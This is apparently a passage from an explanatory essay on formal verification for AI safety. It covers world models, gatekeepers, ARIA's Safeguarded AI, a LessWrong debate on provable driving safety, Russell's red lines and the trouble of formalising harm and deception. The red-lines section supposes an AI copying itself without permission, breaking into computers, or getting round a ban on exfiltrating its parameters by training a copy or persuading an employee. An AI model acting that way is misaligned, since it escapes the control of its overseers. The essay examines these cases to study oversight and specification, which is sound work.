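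- A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects the outside world.
- A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier checks a proof that the system meets the specification in the world model, or that the probability of a violation is below some limit.

This is the M ⊨ φ of model checking on a much larger scale, since M now has to include whatever part of the world the AI might affect. *Guaranteed-Safe AI*, an overview of this research, describes one use, a "gatekeeper" that lets through only provably safe actions. People would then need to trust the gatekeeper, the world model and the specification, but not the AI that proposed the action. The overview adds that researchers would still have to solve "ontology", which includes connecting the world model's terms to real things. For the delivery robot, this was the problem of computing *near* from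 laser scanner readings.

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds work on this idea through its Safeguarded AI programme, which began in 2024. Under the programme's plan, an AI system must supply a proof with each output. The intended uses include balancing an electricity grid. Engineers already have good models of grids and numerical limits for voltage and frequency, so a specification is much easier to write for a grid than for a household robot.

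Critics doubt that the approach can work in open-ended surroundings. *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars*, a post on the forum LessWrong, defends it with a deliberately narrow example, cars that follow RSS. In the comments, the machine learning researcher Tom Dietterich objects that "safety in an open world cannot be proved". A car can learn from past data how noisy its sensors are, but it also has to recognise when it meets something unlike anything in its training data, such as a kangaroo or a new kind of scooter. Dietterich believes nobody can guarantee this.

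The post's author agrees with this as a general claim but still considers the narrow goal worthwhile. A proof that a program has no exploitable bugs is useful even though it doesn't stop a fraudster from talking an employee out of a password. On this view, a guarantee requires each car to drive responsibly but does not need to prevent every accident. Dietterich suggested the name "provable safety modulo assumptions" and proposed measuring progress by how far researchers can shrink the assumptions. The author changed the post's title accordingly.

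The discussion also shows how easy it is to misstate a guarantee in English. The post originally claimed that cars following RSS "will only have accidents if their sensors are incorrect". After a commenter objected, the author changed "have" to "cause". The original wording would have ruled out accidents in which someone else hits the car.

Another commenter in *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars* doubts that provable code can usefully restrict an unproved driving model, because the code would either forbid so much that the car couldn't drive well or allow actions that nobody could prove safe. The results for robots support both sides. Passive safety slowed one robot to 0.12 m/s in a doorway, but Yüksel and Aksaray's filter reduced the FLaRe model's performance by at most 4.5 percentage points. Their filter had the advantage of a known map and a house where nothing moved.

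### Red lines

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and one of Dalrymple's co-authors, argues for starting with a few red lines, things that no AI system may do whatever its purpose. His examples include copying itself without permission, breaking into other computers and helping people to make biological weapons. Developers would have to show before release that their system will not cross these lines, much as the operator of a nuclear power station has to satisfy a regulator that a meltdown is extremely unlikely. If they can't because nobody understands the system well enough, Russell thinks they should build a different kind of system rather than have the requirement dropped.

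Russell's proposal avoids the need for a complete list of harms, since even one proved red line would be worth having. But each line must still be stated precisely. A formula could forbid an AI system from sending its own parameters to an outside computer, but still allow it to train a close copy from scratch or persuade an employee to move the file. The rule about weapons is even harder to specify, because the same explanation of how to grow bacteria can help a student or a terrorist. The proposal is therefore most practical for red lines about the system's own recorded actions.

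### Harm and deception

Some prohibitions, such as "do not cause a patient to fall", can't be written as a formula about a single trace. An LTL formula must have the same truth value for two identical traces. Suppose the delivery robot stops in a corridor, and a patient walks around it and falls. In one hospital, the patient was about to faint and would have fallen anyway. In another, the patient would have walked on safely if the robot had not stopped. The traces can be identical, but the robot caused the fall only in the second hospital. Adding a predicate *caused_fall* would not solve this, because someone would still have to work out when it is true.

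A natural definition is that an action harms someone if it leaves them worse off than they would otherwise have been. This definition needs a baseline. Suppose a robot brings a patient a painkiller after two hours, when a nurse would have brought it after one, and without either the patient would have waited five. The patient waited an hour longer than with the nurse, but three hours less than with no help.

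Even unlimited data may not settle the comparison. Suppose 50 of every 100 patients recover without treatment and 80 recover with a drug. The drug might cure 30 people who would have stayed ill and harm nobody, or it might cure 40 and prevent 10 others from recovering. A clinical trial would show recovery rates of 50% and 80% in both cases, because no patient can be both treated and untreated. A verifier would need a causal model to distinguish such cases, and someone would have to justify that model.

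Requirements that compare traces with one another are called hyperproperties. For example, a hospital might require that the robot's route never reveal a patient's diagnosis. To check this, software takes pairs of traces whose inputs differ only in the diagnosis and confirms that the routes are the same. A model checker can do this for a small model, because the model contains both traces. A runtime monitor can't do it by itself, because it observes only the trace that happened.

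Deception depends on beliefs as well as events. If a robot tells a patient that the medicine is on its way when it isn't, the statement is false, but whether it is a lie depends on what information the robot had and whether it was trying to mislead the patient. Logics of knowledge can express part of this by treating an agent as knowing something if it is true in every trace that so far looks the same to the agent as the actual one, which again means comparing traces. For a large AI model, researchers would first have to establish what counts as its beliefs and intentions.

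A designer can instead use a rule about events, such as G (says_on_way → dispatched), which lets the robot say a medicine is on its way only if the pharmacy has sent it. A monitor can check this rule, but the robot could still mislead the patient if the medicine is going to another ward first.

### If proofs become cheap

AI has made very large proofs possible. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's AI, Claude (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026). The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities, which maintain a language for computer-checked mathematics and its main library, certified it correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The proof, as first released, is 17 million lines long, but the statement it proves fits in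 one sentence: every zero of the zeta function, apart from the negative even numbers, has real part ½. Mathematicians had agreed on what this statement meant long before anyone could prove it.

Robot designers rarely start with a specification that everyone accepts. Galois, a company that does formal verification, argues in the essay *Specifications Don't Exist* that verifying a system is "merely expensive" once a good specification exists. Compilers and cryptographic libraries have such specifications because their purpose is easy to state mathematically. If proofs become easy to produce, Galois expects engineers to verify these systems quickly and then get stuck, because even Claude can't tell them what they should want from other systems.

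Galois's main example is the PDF file format, which it spent several years trying to formalise. PDF has an official standard and countless programs that read it, but many real files break the standard and each program repairs them in its own way, so there is no agreement on what counts as a valid PDF. Galois's specification matched neither what existing programs do nor what the company thought they should do. A requirement such as "take care around patients" is far vaguer than a file format with a published standard.

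A theorem about a robot also depends on physical facts that someone still has to measure, such as how well its wheels grip the floor. Tests of model-driven robots already show that the remaining difficulty lies in the formulas. These caused RoboGuard's failures, while its check takes only one pass through an automaton.

Fast proofs should still make specifications easier to write, because an engineer could try dozens of versions of a rule in an afternoon and see what each one permits. Galois repeats a common observation among verification engineers that writing a specification uncovers most of a system's bugs. In its account, the engineer tends to ask whether the specification should allow some unusual behaviour, and the client replies that they haven't thought about that situation.
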